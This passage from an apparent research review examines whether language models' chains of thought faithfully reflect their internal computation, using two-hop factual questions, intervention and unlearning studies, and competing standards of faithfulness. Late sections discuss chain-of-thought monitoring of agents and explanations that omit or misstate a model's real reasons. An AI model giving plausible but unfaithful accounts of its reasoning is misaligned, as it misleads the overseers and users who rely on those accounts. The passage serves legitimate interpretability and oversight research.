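|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% |
| French | 19% | 23% |
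| Russian | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% |

Meng and colleagues call these cases unfaithful, but the model had not written a chain in any of them. The mismatch is between its answers to separate questions, which is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a mismatch between an explanation and the internal states. Some of the mismatch could come from scoring. If a model writes a person's name in the wrong script, word matching could mark the answer wrong even though the model identified the right person.

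Further tests suggest the model was still using the first document. Meng and colleagues measured how much the probability of the right answer changed when they removed parts of the text. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect, and usually for more in the "unfaithful" cases than in the others. Adding documents on similar topics also lowered accuracy more than adding unrelated ones. The model had apparently extracted something useful from the first document even though it could not name the bridge entity when asked.

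The model also showed the opposite failure, answering both sub-questions correctly but the two-hop question incorrectly. These cases made up as much as 18% of its incorrect two-hop answers. Prompting it to answer each sub-question in turn and then combine the results raised its average score on these cases from 7% to 40%, measured by word overlap with the right answer.

### When the chain comes before the answer

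A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" no longer has to find Texas internally when it answers. Pan and colleagues describe research on "iteration heads", attention components that read the model's earlier output and carry intermediate results into the next step.

The internal states relevant to judging a chain written before the answer are those in the forward passes after the chain. States from when the model answers without a written chain are the wrong evidence, because it might take a shortcut then but rely on the written bridge entity when it has one.

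GPT-4o is much more accurate with written steps on hard questions such as those in SOCRATES, which suggests that its answers depend on the chain. But when a model can also answer a question without written steps, its answer might not depend on the chain. The most direct test is to stop the model after "Dallas is in Texas", change "Texas" to "California", and let it continue. If it answers "Sacramento", the answer followed the edited text.

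### Replacing the written bridge entity

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (September 2026) ran this kind of test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, but with invented facts in the prompt. They made 250 problems with two to six hops, in which models had to look up facts about entities with meaningless names and write out each intermediate entity. They analysed the 224 problems that Qwen3-4B solved in the required format and the 120 that Qwen3-1.7B solved.

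They altered each step in two ways. In one test, they replaced the written entity with another and let the model continue. In the other, they left the text unchanged but replaced the internal states at the entity's position with states from a run where that step had a different result. They counted a success only if the model gave the specific answer that followed from the new entity. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

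| Change | Answer follows the new entity |
|---|---|
| Written entity replaced in the text | 88% |
| Internal states at the written entity replaced, layer 8 of 36 | 77% |
| Internal states at the original fact in the prompt replaced | 83% |
| The same states inserted at a random position | 11% |
| Internal states replaced after the answer | 0% |

The gap between editing the text and replacing the states was largest for two-hop problems, at 20 percentage points, and fell to 7 points for six-hop problems. In Qwen3-1.7B, the answer followed the text edit in 68% of cases and the replaced states in 55%. Replacing that model's states worked in 68% of two-hop problems but only 30% of six-hop problems.

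Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, because a model may simply reread the altered text. But a model that uses a written chain has to read it, so rereading is part of the process they want to measure. Their internal replacement may also be the weaker intervention, because it leaves the original entity in the layers below 8, where the model can still access it when processing later words, and cuts off part of a name when the two names differ in length. Even changing the original fact in the prompt worked less often than editing the text.

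Text edits show that a model will follow another entity when one appears in the chain, but not how much its original answer depended on the chain. A model that would have answered "Austin" without the chain might still answer "Sacramento" after reading an edited chain that names "California".

No published figure seems to exist for how often answers follow a replaced bridge entity on two-hop questions about stored facts. The rate could be lower than 88%, because a model that has stored Dallas's location may correct the chain, and a direct association between Dallas and Austin may compete with the chain.

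*LIFT* (2025) offers a way to measure partial effects. It replaces written steps with counterfactual statements, using a collection of arithmetic equations and Wikidata facts, and scores each step by how much the original answer loses:

score of a step = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original chain, and r′ is the chain with one step replaced. If the change to "California" reduces the probability of "Austin" from 95% to 19%, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. The score would be the same whether the lost probability went to "Sacramento" or to unrelated words, so researchers should also measure how much the probability of the answer implied by the new entity rises.

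### Unlearning a stated step

A model can still recall a fact after someone deletes it from the written chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the fact from the model itself. They have the model write a chain and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. Each copy then answers the question without writing a chain. They count the chain as faithful if any copy's answer differs from the original model's.

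This training lowered the probability of the target sentences by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. About 95% to 99% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, so the changes were fairly specific.

Tutek and colleagues used four multiple-choice datasets, none of them made up of two-hop questions with a known bridge entity. The two closest are StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps, and Sports, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. To answer a Sports question, a model may need to identify the athlete's sport, much as it identifies a bridge entity. The researchers compared unlearning with a test in which GPT-4o mini inserted a mistake into one step of the written chain. These are the shares of questions where the answer changed:

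| Model | StrategyQA, step unlearned | StrategyQA, mistake inserted | Sports, step unlearned | Sports, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 32% | 29% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 48% | 65% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 30% | 45% | 37% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22% | 50% | 54% | 52% |

Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness, the opposite of what Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded. But the two comparisons measure different things. After unlearning, the model answers without a chain, so the test concerns the facts behind its latent answer. It doesn't show whether the model reads and uses a chain when one is present.

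This is also why Tutek and colleagues include only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. On SOCRATES, that rule would exclude most of the questions GPT-4o got right with written steps.

Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an answer that stays the same after unlearning: the unlearning did not remove the fact, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the chain was unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

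A changed answer can also mislead. Some steps only restate the conclusion, such as "so the answer is Austin", and unlearning one could change the answer whichever route the model used. For a two-hop question, the step to unlearn is the first hop, "Dallas is in Texas". Researchers would also have to check that the model still knows other facts about Dallas, because broader damage could weaken the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

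Zaman and Srivastava found that the choice of test can change which model looks more faithful. They examined chains that followed a hint without mentioning it, again on multiple-choice questions. At least half of the Llama 3.2 3B chains they could evaluate counted as faithful under the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B did worse on that test but relatively well on another, which replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. Gemma's answers may depend more on its written chains, while those chains may correspond less closely to the stored knowledge behind its latent answers.

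Another approach is to read the model's internal states while it writes the chain. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), used the J-lens to track which words became readable during the chain, and trained a classifier on the patterns to detect whether the chain was faithful. Its average balanced accuracy was 75% for Qwen3 and 74% for Llama 3.1, compared with 50% for guessing. The five datasets included algebra, logic and biology problems but no set of two-hop factual questions. The classifier also relies on general signs of faithful reasoning, such as words associated with checking, so it can't show whether a model used a particular bridge entity.

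### A protocol for each kind of chain

For an explanation written after the answer, the comparison should use the states that produced the answer:

1. Choose questions for which the model knows both facts and can't guess the answer from part of the wording. Record its internal states as it answers.
2. Ask for a fixed number of explanations. Note whether each one names the right bridge entity, a wrong one or none.
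3. Search the recorded states for both the named entity and the right one. Measure false matches by searching for bridge entities from other questions, and by asking about the same head entity in a question that doesn't need the bridge.
4. Run the original question again without an explanation, replace the named entity in the internal states, and measure the scores of the old and new answers.
5. Treat the explanation as supported if the answer moves towards the one that the new entity implies. If the readout finds nothing, leave the case undecided unless other evidence points to a shortcut.

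For a chain written before the answer, the test should change what the model reads:

1. Ask for a latent answer first, to see whether the model can manage without the chain.
2. Let the model write its chain and stop it after the bridge entity. Replace that entity with one that leads to a different answer, and check that the model knows the second fact about the replacement.
3. Let the model continue. Measure the probability of both answers, and note any case where the model corrects the edit.
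4. Repeat the test with a harmless change, such as "the Lone Star State" for "Texas". The answer should stay the same.
5. Replace the whole chain with filler of the same length. If "Austin" keeps most of its score, the model can reach it from the question alone, even if it also follows the written chain.

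## Choosing which route to judge a stated chain against

Suppose a model answers "Austin" and explains that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. Suppose researchers also find that both this two-step route and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributed to the answer. Whether the explanation is faithful then depends on what faithfulness requires, which more measurement can't settle.

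Faithfulness is usually defined as how accurately an explanation represents a model's reasoning, following Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The Dallas chain is plausible because a person would reason that way, but this isn't evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on human ratings of explanations or on correct answers. A model that places Dallas in Oklahoma and answers "Oklahoma City" may still be describing its reasoning accurately.

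The definition doesn't cover processes with two routes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests fill such gaps with assumptions, and two-hop questions cast doubt on at least two of these. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a model that composes and a model that takes the shortcut can both answer "Austin", and the Dallas chain correctly describes only one of them. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, but a model could take different routes for the similar questions about Dallas and Burlington.

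Several standards are possible, and the invented values from the earlier two-route example help to compare them. In that example, the compositional route gives Austin 3 units of support and the shortcut gives it 2. Either route is enough by itself if Austin needs 1.5 units to beat its strongest rival, but the model needs both if Austin needs 4.

### A route that ran and contributed

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain "causal" if its steps correspond to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer. The Dallas chain meets this standard if recalling Texas raised the score for Austin, even if other things raised it too. They consider this standard looser than faithfulness, because a causal chain may leave out other important pathways. They still value it because the reader learns some of the steps that contributed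 to the answer.

Patel and colleagues' experiment, which suppressed and doubled the features for a state or country, tests this standard directly. Bhan and colleagues' two-hop score is easier to pass because it only checks whether the named entity is present. They treat its presence as a strong indication that it mattered because they assume a model must either compute the bridge entity or use a shortcut, but it could do both.

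Under the contribution standard, a chain can pass even if its contribution is tiny. If Texas added 0.1 units of support and the shortcut added 5, the chain would pass, but it would poorly explain why the model said "Austin". Researchers could set a minimum contribution, though any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. They could also report the size of the contribution, here about 2%, instead of a pass or fail.

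Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally for degrees of faithfulness. An explanation only approximates a model's reasoning, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg think searching for one is unproductive. They would prefer a way to judge when a method of explanation is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. For example, chains about countries might be faithful enough even if chains about years were not.

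This kind of grading differs from measuring a route's share of the support. Researchers might be sure that Texas supplied 60% of the support for Austin, in which case the figure describes the model. They might instead be 60% sure that Texas supplied all of the support, in which case the figure describes the strength of the evidence.

### The route that contributed most

A stricter standard is that the route in the chain must have contributed more than any other. None of the two-hop studies seems to defend this standard, but it is a natural way to rule out chains whose route contributed only a tiny amount. If an explanation has room for only one route, it should describe the main one. With the invented values, Texas supplies 3 of the 5 units, so the chain passes.

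However, the verdict can depend on a very small difference. If the compositional route supplied 2.4 units of support and the shortcut 2.6, a chain describing the compositional route would fail even though it described almost half of the support.

Whether the chain passes can also depend on how researchers count the routes. Suppose half of those 2.6 units came from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and the other half from a merged step that leads from cities to state capitals. If researchers count these as separate routes with 1.3 units each, the compositional route becomes the largest and the chain passes. They can avoid this by deciding in advance to compare everything that uses the bridge entity with everything that doesn't. No similar rule solves the problem of near ties, so reporting the shares is usually more informative.

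### Whether the answer depended on Texas

For full faithfulness, Barez and colleagues require more than contribution: the conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, and each step must be relevant to the conclusion. To test relevance, they suggest replacing a step with its negation. If the model gives the same answer after reading that Dallas is not in Texas, the original step was irrelevant. Tutek and colleagues apply a similar standard to stored facts in their unlearning test, where they count a chain as faithful only if removing one of its steps from the model changes the answer.

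This standard rules out chains that play no part in producing the answer. It works less well when either route alone is enough to produce the answer, because then no explanation that names only one route can pass. Removing Texas leaves the answer unchanged, so the Dallas chain fails, and a chain that described only the shortcut would fail for the same reason.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar case where a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They conclude that the step had little causal effect and suggest redundant pathways as a cause. The deletion shows that the model could reach the answer without the step, but the step may still have contributed when it was present.

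*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own step-removal test. If a model had redundant pathways, its chain would look decorative even if the model reasoned through several routes. Yet the paper also says that a changed answer is necessary for faithfulness. The two claims can't both be right, because a model that reasons through a step but could also manage without it would be a counterexample to the second.

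The paper also bounds this effect. If a model has k independent pathways, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. In the Dallas example, k is 2, so removing Texas disrupts one of the two pathways and doesn't change the answer. The bound holds only for steps that the pathways don't share. Both pathways start from "Dallas", so removing it would disrupt both.

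Philosophers have long discussed cases like this, in which either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes overdetermination, in which both causes operate, from preemption, in which one prevents the other from operating. In the paper's example, Alice is refused a loan because she is a woman, before anyone checks her credit. Her credit was bad, so she would have been refused even if she had been a man. In both forms, changing one cause alone leaves the outcome the same.

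One of the solutions the paper mentions is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. This gives sensible results for Dallas:

- If Austin needs 1.5 units, the compositional route is sufficient alone, so it counts as a cause. So does the shortcut.
- If Austin needs 4 units, only the two routes together are sufficient, and each is necessary to the pair. Both count.
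- If Texas adds 0.1 units beside a shortcut that adds 5, and Austin needs 1.5, Texas doesn't count. The shortcut is enough without it, and 0.1 units would never be enough alone.

None of the two-hop studies seems to have used this test, although it would deal with both redundant routes and tiny contributions. Preemption would still complicate the test. Suppose finding Austin through the shortcut stops the model from looking up the capital of Texas. If researchers block the shortcut to see whether the compositional route is sufficient, they may start a lookup that didn't happen in the original run, so they also have to check that the compositional route was active in that run.

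The model would have said "Austin" without the route the chain describes, but with less support. Without Texas, Austin's lead over its rival would fall from 3.5 units to 0.5. The Dallas chain therefore helps to explain how the model reached "Austin" and why the answer was so secure. It doesn't explain why the model answered "Austin" instead of something else, because a full explanation would have to mention that either route was enough.

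### Incomplete chains and false ones

Barez and colleagues also require a faithful chain to be complete, meaning that it reports every important pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that supports this. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs could explain the system by A alone, by B alone, or by both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are equally small. The paper concludes that, with only this evidence, the right report is that either pathway is enough.

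Interventions can show that both components matter. Setting A to 0 while X is 1 leaves the output at 1, so A is not the only pathway. The same test on B shows that B is not the only pathway either. In larger networks, finding the right interventions is an open problem, according to the paper, because redundant pathways may exist only in some contexts.

If both routes contributed to the Dallas answer, a complete explanation would be something like "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin, and I also associate Dallas with Austin directly." The usual chain leaves out the direct association. If only the shortcut contributed, the usual chain is a false description of the process.

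Zaman and Srivastava separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness. They argue that a chain can leave something out and still reflect the model's reasoning, because a transformer spreads its computation over many components and a short explanation in words has to compress and select. They add that current models aren't trained to report every internal step.

They admit that sampling more chains can't show whether the model used several routes and reported only one, or used a single route and left out part of it. They say that separating these cases would require experiments in which researchers know which routes are active. Two-hop questions could help, because researchers can train a model on invented facts with or without a direct link between the head and answer entities.

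Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction but apply it inconsistently. They describe chains that omit a latent shortcut as "lossy, not false", which fits cases where the shortcut ran alongside the reasoning in the chain. But they also apply this description when the answer comes "fully or partly" from a different route. If the answer came fully from the shortcut, a chain that says the model reached Austin through Texas is false.

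In one example from Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using some features that work like a lookup table and others that calculate. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as leaving out the lookup table. But if the model did nothing that corresponds to carrying, the explanation was false as well as incomplete.

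The wording of a chain affects how serious an omission is. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" leaves open whether the model also used another route, although many readers would probably assume it didn't. "I worked this out only from the state" would be false if the shortcut had contributed. The request matters too, because asking for "a simple explanation", as Bhan and colleagues did, invites models to leave things out.

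The main difficulty with the completeness standard is deciding what a chain must include. Barez and colleagues expect a chain to report only the critical internal computations. If a computation is critical only when removing it would change the answer, then neither route is critical when either alone could produce the answer, and a chain that mentioned neither would count as complete. Judging completeness therefore requires measuring how much each route contributes to the answer and setting the minimum contribution that a chain must report.

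### Predicting the answer after a change

Another approach is to judge a chain by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, proposed earlier by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in which people try to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava similarly suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the prediction.

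This test would be far too easy for the original Dallas question, because the chain contains the answer. A better test is to change the intermediate fact. If Texas leads to Austin because Austin is its capital, then replacing Texas with California should lead to Sacramento. Neither pair of researchers proposes this test, but it fits Barez and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation as a simplified but correct causal model of the computation. Such a model should respond to changes as the original computation does.

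Researchers can test this standard without first agreeing on how to divide the model into routes, but the result depends on the change they make. Suppose Texas gives Austin 3 units of support and the shortcut gives it 2. Replacing Texas with California moves the 3 units to Sacramento and leaves Austin with 2. If the rival answer has 1.5 units, Sacramento wins, as the chain predicts. If the rival has 4, the rival wins, so the chain's prediction is wrong even though Austin originally needed the support from Texas to win.

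Removing Texas without replacing it gives the opposite results. When either route is enough, the model still answers Austin, which would surprise anyone who took the stated chain to describe the only route. When the model needs both routes, it no longer answers Austin, as they would expect.

A strong intervention could also make a chain look better than it is. The Dallas chain would correctly predict the results of Lindsey and colleagues' strong Texas swaps even if the model normally relied heavily on the shortcut. Replacements of ordinary strength would be a fairer test. Researchers could also try many replacements and report how often the chain correctly predicts the result, which would give the graded judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg want.

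Bhan and colleagues came close to this standard when they changed the second relation in a question, for example by asking for a film director's father instead of the director's country. They expected the model to make more errors on the changed question if it had explained its correct answer to the original with the wrong bridge entity, especially where that explanation matched its internal states. In their full set of questions, the results for the two larger Gemma models supported this prediction, but the result for the smallest was close to zero.

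### When the chain comes first

A chain written before the answer can help produce that answer, so it seems reasonable to judge the chain by its effect on the answer rather than by the route the model would have taken without the chain.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should normally study a model's internal states and treat its written text as only a partial view of them. But he makes an exception for systems that need the visible steps to reach the answer, as when a separate program computes the answer from what the model writes. Barez and colleagues discuss a related view, that models need to write out their steps on difficult tasks, so the chain is part of the computation on those tasks. They conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

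Zaman and Srivastava measured the effect of written chains in their experiments with hints. They separated the influence that a hint had through the chain from the influence it had directly:

direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Here x is the original question and x′ is the same question with a hint. The model wrote chain c for x and chain c′ for x′, and p is the probability of the hinted answer. When the hint came from a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of the smaller models, even though the analysed chains never mentioned the hint. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two datasets, but smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two datasets. When hidden metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. For Qwen3 32B, chains written with the metadata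 hint made the hinted answer less likely.

The same method could work for two-hop questions. Let x be the question about Dallas and x′ the same question about Oakland, and stop each chain after the state, before it names the capital. Suppose the probability of "Sacramento" is 1% when the model reads the Dallas question and "Dallas is in Texas". It rises to 6% if only the question changes to Oakland, and to 81% if only the chain changes to "Oakland is in California". The direct effect is then 5 percentage points and the indirect effect is 80, so the model mostly follows the chain. (These figures are invented.)

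Stopping the chain before it states the answer is essential. If it already says "the capital of Texas is Austin", the model could copy "Austin", and the chain's large effect would be little evidence of reasoning. The extra tokens could also help regardless of their content, as filler tokens sometimes do. Wang therefore proposes changing the chain's content while keeping the amount of computation fixed, and checking that the same amount of computation without that content doesn't have the same effect.

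Wang also thinks that a strong case for the chain would require the model to commit internally to an answer only after writing the text. This may be too strict, because the chain can contribute even when the model is already leaning towards the answer. For example, a model might give "Austin" a probability of 60% after reading the question and 99% after writing that Dallas is in Texas.

Judging a chain by its own effect therefore doesn't avoid the problem of two routes. The model may be able to reach "Austin" from either the question or the written chain. If so, it still answers "Austin" when researchers remove the chain, although that answer's score may fall.

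### Four cases and their verdicts

The table applies each standard to the Dallas chain in four cases. In the first, Austin gets 3 units of support from composition alone, and in the second, it gets 2 units from the shortcut alone. The third and fourth cases have both routes. Austin needs 1.5 units in the first three cases and 4 in the fourth. All the cases assume that the routes don't compensate for each other and that the rival's score stays fixed. The last row also assumes that any compositional route takes Texas from the written chain.

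| Standard | Composition only | Shortcut only | Both routes, either sufficient | Both routes, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The route through Texas contributed | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| That route contributed most | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| The answer depended on that route | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| The chain reports every route that contributed | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful (incomplete) | Unfaithful (incomplete) |
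| The chain predicts the answer when California replaces Texas | Faithful (Sacramento) | Unfaithful (still Austin) | Faithful (Sacramento) | Unfaithful (the rival wins) |
| A chain written first affected the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Affected the score but not the answer | Faithful |

The choice among these standards matters mainly when a model uses both routes at once, because almost all of them lead to the same verdict when it uses only one.

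Dependence and prediction give opposite results in both mixed cases. When the rival answer is weak, the model still answers Austin after Texas is removed, but it also answers Sacramento after Texas is replaced with California. When the rival answer is strong, the model does neither.

Some verdicts also depend on which route is stronger. If composition supplied 2 units and the shortcut 3, the chain would fail the "contributed most" standard in both mixed cases. It would also fail the prediction standard when either route is enough, since Austin would beat Sacramento by 3 units to 2. The other verdicts would stay the same.

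### Matching the standard to the purpose

Jacovi and Goldberg ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, so the standard should depend on how the explanation will be used.

The prediction standard is the most relevant for predicting what a model will say after someone corrects a fact. Suppose a company moves its headquarters to another country and the model's developers update the model. A chain that names the old headquarters may describe a route that contributed to the original answer, but a shortcut could still keep that answer in place after the update. Predicting the new answer therefore also requires knowing how strong the shortcut is, which is a reason to want a complete chain. Researchers should test predictions with the same editing method the developers will use, because some edits fail to reach the second hop even when the chain describes the original process correctly.

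To find out whether a model can reason without writing out its steps, the test should be whether the compositional route alone is enough to produce the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar measure for explanations that pick out parts of the input, which checks whether the model gives the same answer when it sees only those parts. The dependence standard, which tests whether the answer depends on composition, would be misleading here. It would miss the model's ability to reach "Austin" by composition when the other route is also enough by itself. It would also count cases where the model needs both routes and composition alone would not have produced the answer.

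This purpose matters for oversight through written reasoning, but Balesni and colleagues doubt that two-hop questions are the best test of such oversight. They suggest having an AI agent attempt a realistic task while another model monitors its chain of thought, since what matters is whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. A chain can pass such a test without being complete because, as Barez and colleagues note, a monitor can benefit as long as the chain reveals some information about malicious intent.

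Faithfulness may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust one answer. Anyone can check that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and these facts make the answer correct whichever route the model took. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar argument about medicine. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook knowledge, and the explanation could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They warn that the explanation could also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors.

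Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the facts, or when the reasons affect whether a decision is acceptable. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that somebody will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The completeness standard is the safest here because a chain could describe a real and legitimate reason while omitting another that the judge would reject, which is far more harmful than omitting an association between Dallas and Austin.

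Many researchers already rely on chains in settings like this. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

People judging a single answer can rarely intervene on the model. They could use evidence from similar questions, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggest in proposing to grade faithfulness over a range of inputs. If interventions supported 90 of 100 chains about the capitals of countries, that would be a good reason to believe the next such chain, but a poor reason to believe one that goes through somebody's birth year.
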